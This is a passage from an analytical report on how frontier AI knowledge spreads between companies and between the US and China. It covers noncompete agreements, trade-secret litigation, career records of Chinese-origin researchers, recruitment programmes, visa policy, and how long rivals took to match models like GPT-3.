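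Secrecy towards outsiders may even encourage people to leave. DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, adding a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Nolan reports that DeepMind's recruitment weakened over the same period, and Zeki's researchers suspect that the rules put off people who wanted to publish. If they are right, the rules slowed the leak of knowledge through papers but sped it up through resignations.

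Business Insider, citing former employees, reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used noncompete agreements to keep some British staff from joining a competitor for six months or a year, while continuing to pay them. British courts can enforce such agreements if they consider them reasonable.

The lag formula suggests that a wait like this could have much of the effect of a complete ban. In the earlier invented example, with papers delivering two improvements a year, stopping all movement raised the average leak time from four months to six. Making every recruit wait six months instead raises it to 5.3 months, because papers will usually have delivered the improvement before the recruit can start. The six-month wait lengthens the lead by about 16 days, compared with 21 for a one-year wait and 25 for a ban.

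A wait is a much weaker substitute for a ban when papers and the other routes are slow. If they deliver only 0.5 improvements a year, a six-month wait adds about a month and a half to the lead, while a ban adds six and a half months. These estimates also assume that the rule covers everyone who could leave. DeepMind's agreements cover some people in Britain, but their American colleagues working on the same models can resign and start at OpenAI almost immediately.

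### Why California lets skill move freely

California law voids contracts that bar a person from a lawful profession or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. So an AI company there can't hold its staff to noncompetes the way Michigan employers could after 1985. It can still sue over trade secrets, which are valuable information it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, but a researcher's general skill doesn't qualify.

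Courts in some states can block a person from taking a new job on the theory that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets. California courts reject this theory, so an employer there needs evidence about particular information. In Silvaco v. Intel (2010), a California court held that possessing a trade secret without using it was not misappropriation. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, federal courts in the region have applied the same principle and refused to infer use just because someone took a similar job at a rival.

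xAI has tested how far this protects the new employer. In September 2025 it asked a judge for an emergency order to stop a former engineer, Xuechen Li, from joining OpenAI, alleging theft of secrets about its Grok models, as Daily Journal's *xAI seeks emergency order blocking ex-engineer from joining OpenAI* (2025) reported. It sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential material, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, Lin wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

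xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June, this time for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin also found that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explained. That leaves a good deal of room for the conversations through which knowledge spreads. xAI has appealed, and MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that its opening brief, filed in August, accuses the judge of misapplying federal trade-secret law.

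If the suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the thorniest questions in such cases. Copied code can leave a trace, but a warning that some approach fails at large scale leaves almost none, because its only effect is that the new employer never runs the experiment. The law is therefore weakest at protecting what may be a recruit's most valuable knowledge.

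Apple's suit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees, filed in July 2026, has got further, though it concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of people it was considering hiring. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has in turn accused one of its own former employees of taking files about an unreleased AI product to Apple. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that in late October the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details of its recruitment practices, so a trial could reveal what an AI company asks the people it hires from a rival.

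## Records of where Chinese and American AI researchers work

Most researchers who move between AI companies stay in the same country, so their moves don't directly change the American lead over China. One explanation for the short lead is that Chinese researchers train in the United States, learn how its best laboratories work and take the knowledge home. If that is right, either many should have gone back, or the few who did should have made an unusually large difference.

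Several groups have checked this against career records. Most look at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. They classify a researcher as Chinese in origin if their first degree is from a Chinese university. This is a rough proxy, since it leaves out people who grew up in China but went to college in America.

### Most of those who went to America stayed

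At the end of the 2010s, many Chinese AI researchers abroad could have returned to China. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* described a study of the conference's papers from the decade up to 2018. About three quarters of the Chinese-origin authors were working outside China, and 85 percent of those were in the United States.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked one such group. A random sample of papers at the 2019 conference had 675 authors, including exactly 100 people of Chinese origin studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts.

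Sheehan found this "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The six years included visa delays, a pandemic that cut most flights between the two countries, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

The sample is small, with ten departures out of 100, so the true share that left for China could plausibly be between 6 and 17 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by where they are headquartered, so they would count someone at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing as working for an American institution.

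Six years may also be too short a period. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, which covers 10,969 researchers, puts the usual delay before a return at seven to ten years. Some of the 87 were students in 2019 and may still go back. In other sciences, the share who stay seems to have declined slowly. More than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83 percent, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI.

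### How China overtook the United States without an exodus

While most of those 100 people stayed where they were, China overtook the United States as the country where the largest share of the conference's authors work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The table combines its results with Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019.

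| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Other counts differ by a few points but show the same large shift toward China. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. The Economist sampled almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found 32 percent at American organisations and 37 percent at Chinese ones.

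Chinese-origin authors working in China made up 26 percent of all authors in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, a rise of 13 points (calculated by multiplying the last two rows of the table). China's total share rose by 13.5 points, from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, according to the exact figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Researchers who started out in China therefore account for nearly all of the increase. About half of it came from their growing share of the conference, and about half from a larger proportion of them working in China.

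Someone who works in China may have come back from abroad or may never have left. The Economist's figures allow a rough estimate of how many did each. In 2025, 68 percent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China. Among those with a graduate degree from abroad, 28 percent had gone back. Suppose that everyone without a foreign graduate degree worked in China, and let g be the share who had one:

(1 − g) + 0.28g = 0.68

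This gives g = 0.44. So 56 percent of Chinese-origin authors had stayed in China for their studies, and only 12 percent had taken a degree abroad and come back. If some of those with purely Chinese degrees in fact worked abroad, the share of returnees would be even smaller. Returnees with foreign graduate degrees therefore made up less than a fifth of the Chinese-origin authors working in China. (The estimate misses people who worked abroad without taking a degree there.)

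In 2019, about a third of Chinese-origin authors worked in China, and 12 percent of those with foreign graduate degrees had returned. The same calculation for that year shows that 24 percent of all Chinese-origin authors had stayed in China and 9 percent had returned. The share working in China rose by 35 percentage points in six years, and returnees accounted for about three of those points. The rate of return more than doubled, but this added little to the total because a much smaller share of Chinese graduates had gone abroad than in 2019.

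On these figures, the 2025 conference may have had as many as 1,600 authors in China with graduate degrees from abroad. That would be a small share but far more people than in 2019, because the conference had grown so much.

That growth also means America's share could fall without its research community shrinking. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, more than twice as many worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2019, and about 15 times as many in China. The number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States probably tripled, since The Economist found that they still made up about 35 percent of authors at American institutions.

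The Carnegie Endowment also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures roughly match the difference between the number of sampled authors who took their first degrees in each country and the number who now work there. They therefore add up moves made over whole careers, and would show a large Chinese loss even if nobody had left China that year.

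Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, says in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) that Chinese AI companies have become attractive employers and that stricter American visa rules push researchers away. Fewer students now seem to want to leave China. The share of engineering students at Tsinghua University in Beijing who apply for American doctorates fell from 50 percent to 20 percent after the pandemic, according to Index.vn's *China’s AI talent returns from the United States*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

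### Conference authors and frontier staff

Few people who build frontier models need to publish at NeurIPS, and some of their employers prefer that they don't. The Economist points out that many of America's best researchers now work in secretive companies, while Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion and Chinese companies are more open about their methods. America's share of NeurIPS authors could therefore fall partly because its researchers have stopped publishing.

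The Economist checked 483 people on the published list of GPT-5 contributors and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the proportion among the conference authors at American institutions. The list included marketing and design staff, which probably explains some of the difference. But half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence unit were from China, according to a leaked list.

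Staff at frontier AI developers also aren't always prominent academics. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that half of the 265 people credited on OpenAI's safety report for o1 had 338 citations or fewer, which a well-known professor might get from a single paper. So conference records are a reasonable guide to the supply of people a developer could hire, but a poor guide to how many people in each country know how to train a frontier model.

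### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, credits large teams on its papers, so its workforce can be studied more directly. Zegart and Johnston looked up everyone credited on its first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, and traced where they had worked from the addresses on their publications. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution extended this to seven papers and 356 authors.

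The catalogue had past affiliations for 271 of the authors, and 145 of them (53.5 percent) had never been based outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent were now in China. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

Zegart and Johnston concluded from the first study that American institutions were acting as stepping stones for researchers who then went home, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that nearly nine in ten stayed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and followed them forward, whereas Zegart and Johnston started with people on a Chinese company's papers and looked back. Suppose 100 researchers go to America and ten return, all to the same company. A survey of that company would find that everyone with American experience had gone home, even though 90 percent had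 stayed in America. DeepSeek's records can therefore show how much its staff rely on foreign experience, but not how well the United States keeps the people it trains.

The records also contain some odd careers. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's researchers include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a manufacturer of fuel cells. One member of DeepSeek's core group had supposedly worked in Britain for Pharmaron, which does research for drug makers. OpenAlex has probably merged the records of different people with the same name, which happens easily with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. If so, the share of DeepSeek's researchers who never left China is higher than 53.5 percent. Because a merged record adds up several people's citations, the errors may also inflate the average for the 80 researchers with American links, which at 4,108 citations is the highest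 of any group in the study.

The 31 people who worked on all seven papers provide the best evidence in these records that returnees are important. Only ten of them had spent their entire recorded careers in China, a smaller proportion than among all the authors, so foreign experience may be concentrated among the people who matter most to DeepSeek. However, people who publish more are more likely to be confused with someone else, and many of the stays abroad were short. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had them for only one year.

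The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a degree from outside China. This can be consistent with the Hoover records, because a visiting student gets a foreign address without taking a degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, describing the whole team as "entirely educated in China". Neither The Economist nor Brookings establishes that everyone on the full author list was educated only in China.

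DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, so at least one Chinese developer got close to the frontier with a team whose members had mostly never worked or studied in America. Other Chinese developers may rely more on people who trained abroad.

Some researchers have worked for American companies without leaving China. After a doctorate in Hong Kong, Kaiming He joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he co-wrote the paper on residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. He is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. A record that counts only border crossings would count his Beijing years as purely Chinese experience and would show that his expertise ended up in the United States.

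### A few returnees may matter more than the total

Even a few departures could matter, because a lead can depend on a handful of people. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left did unusually well. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

Returnees may also improve their colleagues' research. The Stanford brief summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and colleagues on elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The number of scientists who returned to China each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. After a local scientist first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of the local scientist's work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent after three years. The local scientists had all worked with people abroad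 before, so the gain probably didn't come only from having a foreign contact.

The paper also found that one extra returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. It seems strange that being near a returnee would help more than working with one. Institutions that were already improving may have attracted returnees more easily, although the researchers accounted for each institution's earlier strength. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and the paper doesn't cover AI. The 15 percent gain also took three years to appear, several times longer than the American lead over China.

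Some AI researchers return home with academic training, and others with recent knowledge of a frontier laboratory. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, is the most successful example of the first group. Yang earned a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead author of several widely cited papers, and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and its Kimi K3 model was about five months behind the American frontier by one estimate.

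Yang has probably done more than any other returnee to shorten the American lead. Yang contributed research ability, experience and a reputation that must have helped with investors and recruits, rather than an American company's latest methods. Yang's best-known papers came out in 2019, before GPT-3, and anyone could read them. It is hard to say how much of the ability, experience and reputation came from Yang's time in Pittsburgh. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in China and built an equally prominent company.

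Yao Shunyu and Wu Yonghui had much more recent knowledge. Yao left OpenAI for Tencent but has run Tencent's merged model unit only since July 2026, so it is too soon to judge the effect on the company's models.

After many years at Google, Wu left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead language model development at ByteDance. About a year later, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was the top Chinese model in the user ratings that Stanford's AI Index reported. Wu's move is the best example for the view that people from frontier laboratories close the gap. But ByteDance also had a large research team and far more money than most Chinese developers, so it might have done as well without Wu. Any specific methods Wu remembered from Google would have been about a year old when the model came out, so Wu's judgement and experience probably mattered more.

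Comparing the companies that hired such people with those that didn't could miss part of their effect. For example, the specialists who left ByteDance for its Chinese rivals could have given companies that had never hired anyone from an American laboratory something Wu brought from Google.

Wu and Yao cannot be the reason the lead was short in the first place. Chinese models already trailed by only seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Most of that period was over before Wu or Yao could have influenced a Chinese model. The gap has not clearly narrowed since, with estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2026 ranging from about four to eight months, but the two may have helped stop it from growing while American companies sped up.

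Other people with similar knowledge may have returned earlier without attracting attention, but there is no public count of them. The closest figure is in the Financial Times report, which found that more than 30 AI researchers had left the United States for China in 12 months. Not all of them will have come from frontier laboratories or gone on to build language models. Roger Jiang, for example, left OpenAI to start a robotics company in Shenzhen.

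The number could rise. If Chinese researchers tend to go home seven to ten years after their doctorates, many of those who finished around 2019 and then joined American AI companies will be deciding about now whether to return. Those who do would bring several years of experience building large models, which Yang's generation could not have had when it left. The Chinese government has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*, so it seems to think that its own researchers also know things worth protecting.

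## Programmes that recruit researchers and rules that restrict them

China's new travel limits are one of many attempts by governments to influence where researchers work. For more than a decade, China has paid scientists to come home. The United States has prosecuted some Chinese-born researchers, refused visas to others and tried to charge companies about $100,000 for hiring a skilled worker from abroad. Any of these measures could change how long the American lead lasts, but only if it affects people who know something the other country needs.

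### Paying scientists to come home

The Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 and offered leading scientists abroad money and research support to work in China. It often let recruits keep their American posts, or even encouraged them to, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Recruits who kept their posts could continue learning from their American laboratories, whereas the knowledge of those who returned to China for good would become dated. American investigators noticed this and treated the plan as a possible channel for espionage.

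A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010. It recruited scientists and engineers under 40 working overseas and required them to move to China full time. Each recruit received a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and between 1 million and 3 million yuan to set up a laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*.

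These sums were generous for a young professor but are small by AI company standards. Even the largest package, about $490,000, is less than a junior research scientist at OpenAI earns in a year and a half, and would buy very little compute.

As American scrutiny grew, Chinese officials stopped publicising the plan and newer programmes took over much of its work. One of them is Qiming, which JST, a Japanese government research agency, lists as the "Enlightenment Plan". Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming recruits, many of them chip specialists, typically got signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan.

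Companies now do much of the recruiting themselves. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all looked for returnees at NeurIPS 2025, KrASIA reported. Some researchers return mainly for the chance to run something. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Yang Zhilin had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him. He went back to China because he would have regretted not trying to start a company.

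### What the young recruits achieved

The most careful evaluation of the youth branch is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, published in *Science* by Shi, Liu and Wang (2023). They compared 339 scientists who accepted a place in the programme's first four cohorts with 73 who turned one down and remained overseas, to see whom the programme attracted. They then compared the returnees' later publications with those of Chinese scientists who had stayed abroad.

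The recruits were good scientists, but as a group their output before returning fell below the top category. Times Higher Education wrote that the programme was not yet attracting "the cream of the crop". The strongest young scientists probably already had laboratories and grants abroad, so they had the least to gain from the offer.

After returning, the recruits published more than their peers overseas, in journals of every quality tier. Most of the gain was in papers that listed the returnee as last author, a position that in laboratory sciences usually goes to the head of the group. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the gain to better funding and larger teams. A scientist who left a junior job in an American laboratory to run one in China now had a staff, and the head of a laboratory is normally named as an author on its staff's papers.

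If money and staff explain the extra papers, the papers are weak evidence that know-how from abroad increased the recruits' output. Comparing the recruits with equally well-funded scientists who had never left China would help settle this. Counting only the recruits' own papers also misses anything their colleagues learned from them. The study of Chinese returnees by Ru, Tang and colleagues found gains among local co-authors, though not in AI.

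The programme has probably shortened the American lead over China, but slowly and indirectly, because most of its recruits became academics. A recruit who opened a laboratory in 2012 might have had a first doctoral student graduate around 2017. That graduate would have had several years' experience by the time DeepSeek trained R1. Some of the people who now build Chinese models may therefore have learned from professors who had worked abroad, without leaving China themselves. Nobody has measured how common this is, and a count of returnees at AI companies would not include these people.

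### Counting 30 to one

Very few non-Chinese researchers joined the youth programme, as Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* noted. In October 2026, a New York Times article by Zeyi Yang, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that China was still struggling to attract AI researchers from overseas despite a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, it reported, only one in China had "made the opposite journey".

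A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 Chinese researchers leave for America for every one who returns. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) encouraged that reading by describing the one in that ratio as a "reverse move from the United States to China".

The Carnegie Endowment calculated the ratio by dividing the number of researchers who have a first degree from China and work in the United States by the number who have a first degree from the United States and work in China. The ratio therefore leaves out nearly all returnees, such as Yang Zhilin, who has a Chinese first degree and works in China. It also describes where researchers were working in 2025, rather than how many moved that year.

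The ratio of 30 Chinese-origin authors in the United States to each American-origin author in China leaves out many people. About 34 percent of the 10,280 authors Carnegie traced worked in the United States, and roughly 35 percent of those, or about 1,200 people, were of Chinese origin. The ratio therefore implies only about 40 American-origin authors in China, or about 100 if the whole conference followed the same pattern. By comparison, as many as 1,600 authors in China may have had graduate degrees from abroad. The ratio was 46 to one in 2022, but that study used a much smaller sample, so the fall may not mean much.

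China's difficulty in hiring foreigners may limit the range of its research, but it probably does little to protect the American lead. A Chinese engineer who has worked at OpenAI knows as much about its methods as an American colleague, and is more likely to want to live in Beijing.

The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists prominent scientists who moved, including Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who joined Tsinghua University to lead an AI-driven research centre, and Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants. Neither is known for training large language models, so their moves probably have little effect on who leads in frontier AI.

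### The deportation of Qian Xuesen

A government that restricts people because of what they know can also drive them away. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer, went to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 he joined the American mission that questioned Germany's rocket engineers.

In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist, because it suspected him of having been a communist, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to go back to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving because he knew too much, even while the immigration service was trying to deport him. He spent five years under surveillance in California until the government let him go in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners.

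The five-year delay was like a very long noncompete agreement, and it made Qian's knowledge of secret American work less useful. But China also wanted someone who could organise a missile programme and train engineers, and the delay did not reduce his ability to do either. He soon headed the country's first missile research institute. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

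Qian's contribution to China's missile programme is hard to separate from Soviet help. The 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet advisers had worked in China until that year. China would presumably have built missiles without him, but later. The United States lost a scientist who had wanted to stay.

Delaying an AI researcher's move would likewise make their knowledge of current methods more dated, but they would keep their skill and their ability to lead a team.

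### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice began the China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed their links with Chinese institutions. The department ended it in 2022, after accusations of racial profiling and the collapse of several cases.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, studied the China Initiative's effect on scientists of Chinese descent, using the institutional addresses on more than 200 million papers to see when scientists moved. The number leaving the United States had been rising steadily, and it increased by 75 percent after the initiative began. Two thirds of those who left went to China, according to Stanford SCCEI's brief on the study.

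Xie and colleagues also surveyed scientists still in the United States and received 1,304 replies. In the survey, 61 percent had considered leaving and 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), a summary on the science news site Phys.org, adds that 72 percent felt unsafe and 86 percent found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier.

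The initiative is unlikely to explain the whole 75 percent. Departures were already increasing, research jobs in China were getting better, and the pandemic began two years into the period. Scientists who were worried or angry may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, the programme was supposed to protect American technology, and an increase in departures works against that aim.

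In AI, the initiative probably pushed out fewer people. Researchers at OpenAI or Google don't depend on federal grants, and only ten of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 had gone to China by 2025.

The lag formula can illustrate how much a rise in returning researchers could shorten the American lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that returnees bring improvements to China at a rate of 0.2 a year and all other routes deliver 2.8. If returns rise by 75 percent, the average leak time falls from 4 months to 3.8, which shortens the lead by about two days. If the other routes deliver only 0.5 a year, the same rise shortens the lead by more than a month. Driving researchers away therefore shortens the lead most when a government has already closed the other routes.

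The initiative may have lengthened the lead in one way, by discouraging the part-time appointments that had let scientists work in both countries. This effect would have been larger in university research than at frontier AI companies, which would be very unlikely to let employees work for a Chinese competitor over the summer.

### Student visas

In 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States, mainly those with links to institutions that help China's military acquire technology. In November 2026 Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's study, called for the proclamation's repeal in an article summarised by 凤凰网. Chinese graduate students and researchers in science also face shorter visas and more refusals, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*.

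Keeping students out prevents them from later taking an American company's methods home, but most Chinese researchers who came to the United States stayed there. A rule that had kept out everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample would have deprived the United States of nearly nine researchers for each one it stopped from taking knowledge to China. The rate of return has since risen, but among the 2025 conference's Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees, those abroad still outnumbered returnees by about two and a half to one.

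Whether refusing visas is a good trade depends on how much each person matters. One returnee who founds a company like Moonshot could outweigh many who stay in ordinary jobs. But a consulate can't tell which applicants will found such companies, and some of those it turns away would have helped build American models.

Student visa rules have almost no effect on the lead over a few months, but over a decade they could shorten it by reducing the number of researchers in America and increasing the number in China. A student refused a visa in 2020 might otherwise have finished a doctorate in 2025 or 2026, so refusals from that year may only now be starting to reduce the number of researchers American companies can hire.

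Visa rules also do not affect people who never intended to leave their home country. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that the Hoover Institution makes this argument in its study of DeepSeek's staff. The institution contends that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China, because China now produces frontier researchers who never trained or worked abroad.

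### The H-1B fee

Foreign graduates often work for American technology companies on employer-sponsored H-1B visas. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visas for workers hired from outside the United States. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

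A month later the Department of Homeland Security tried again, proposing a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process (Llanos, *The Trump Administration Gives H-1B Visa Fee Another Try*, 2026). The public had until 24 September to comment (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The fee was still a proposal at the end of September, when Stan mentioned it in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

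Frontier companies could easily afford the fee, which is less than a third of one year's pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic and far smaller than the packages Meta offered in 2025. RIETI expected the original fee to make foreign hiring hardest for start-ups, universities and research institutions. A fee like this could therefore begin to help the leading companies stay ahead of smaller American rivals within a year or so.

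The effect on the American lead over China would be slower and would probably be the opposite, because a researcher whom a start-up can't afford to sponsor may take a job in Shanghai or never leave the city. Yu Xie, lead author on the China Initiative study, told CNN that Chinese universities saw recent American policy changes as "a gift from Trump", in a report carried by Egypt Independent. Those changes included a higher price for H-1B visas and cuts to research budgets. Xie had been visiting Chinese universities at the time, so the impression is informed, but it is not a measurement.

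### China's attempts to keep its researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The later restrictions on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek suggest that the government has become stricter.

China is behind at the frontier, so its researchers generally have more to learn than to reveal in a conversation in San Francisco. Visits did much to spread the TEA laser, even when nobody changed jobs. A ban on their travel reduces such contact and could lengthen the American lead within months. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods and releases its models' weights, so keeping its engineers at home protects only what it has chosen not to publish.

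The ban makes it harder for American companies to hire those engineers, which helps Chinese teams stay together. But it may also discourage people China wants back from returning. A Chinese researcher at Google has a good reason to stay in California if they expect to lose the freedom to travel after joining DeepSeek.

US and Chinese restrictions may not affect everyone equally. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects that elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If so, the rules would slow the spread of tacit skills between the two countries but still let through many of the people most likely to know a frontier company's latest methods, and one such person can shorten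 a lead by months.

Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving engineers shares to persuade them to stay. Shares usually become the employee's property over several years, so they discourage resignations for about that long if the company does well. They should help a company like Moonshot protect its lead over other Chinese developers. They also make its engineers more expensive for American companies to hire, which could slightly shorten the American lead. Unlike a travel ban, shares give researchers abroad a reason to come back.

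## How long rivals took to reproduce major models

Records of careers and recruitment show who moved, but rarely whether a rival needed the people it hired. Histories of particular models are better evidence of this because they show what delayed rivals. The table covers five advances since 2020. Each delay runs from the original announcement to the follower's release or publication, except for Gopher, where it runs to the end of training. The compute comparisons are outside estimates.

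| Advance | Follower | Delay | How close | Follower's training compute | Former employees of the originator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | better | 1.9 times the original's | yes |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | about 2% less accurate | 1.4 times | yes |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, November 2020) | RoseTTAFold (academic team) | 7 months | scored 80 against 90 | about half | none known |
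| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 12 months | better | undisclosed | yes |
| GPT-4 | first Chinese model to pass it | 14 months | better | unknown | unknown |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | close on some tests | about a tenth | none known |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 weeks | level on cyber tests | undisclosed | unknown |
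| Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | no match after 3 months | well behind on cyber tests | undisclosed | unknown |

### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published its design and training settings but kept the trained model and the training code private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces what rivals did next, using nine case studies and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Many of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten.

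DeepMind was the first rival to surpass GPT-3. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published, but didn't publish it for another year, so the delay would have looked like 18 months to anyone going by publication dates.

Gopher also involved a researcher who had left the originator, OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, joined DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for safety research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". His move may well have helped DeepMind start early. There is no evidence that he brought OpenAI's methods, and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute it needed.

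Google's own AI laboratories, then separate from DeepMind, had them too. Yet Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model. Cottier thinks this was because OpenAI took the scaling of language models more seriously than DeepMind did, and DeepMind took it more seriously than Google did.

Meta was the first company to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. Susan Zhang, listed first on its OPT-175B paper, had worked at OpenAI, though on a system that played a video game. The paper came out 23 months after GPT-3's, but the project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta published about four months after training ended. It must therefore have started about 16 months after OpenAI's announcement, so most of the delay came before the project began.

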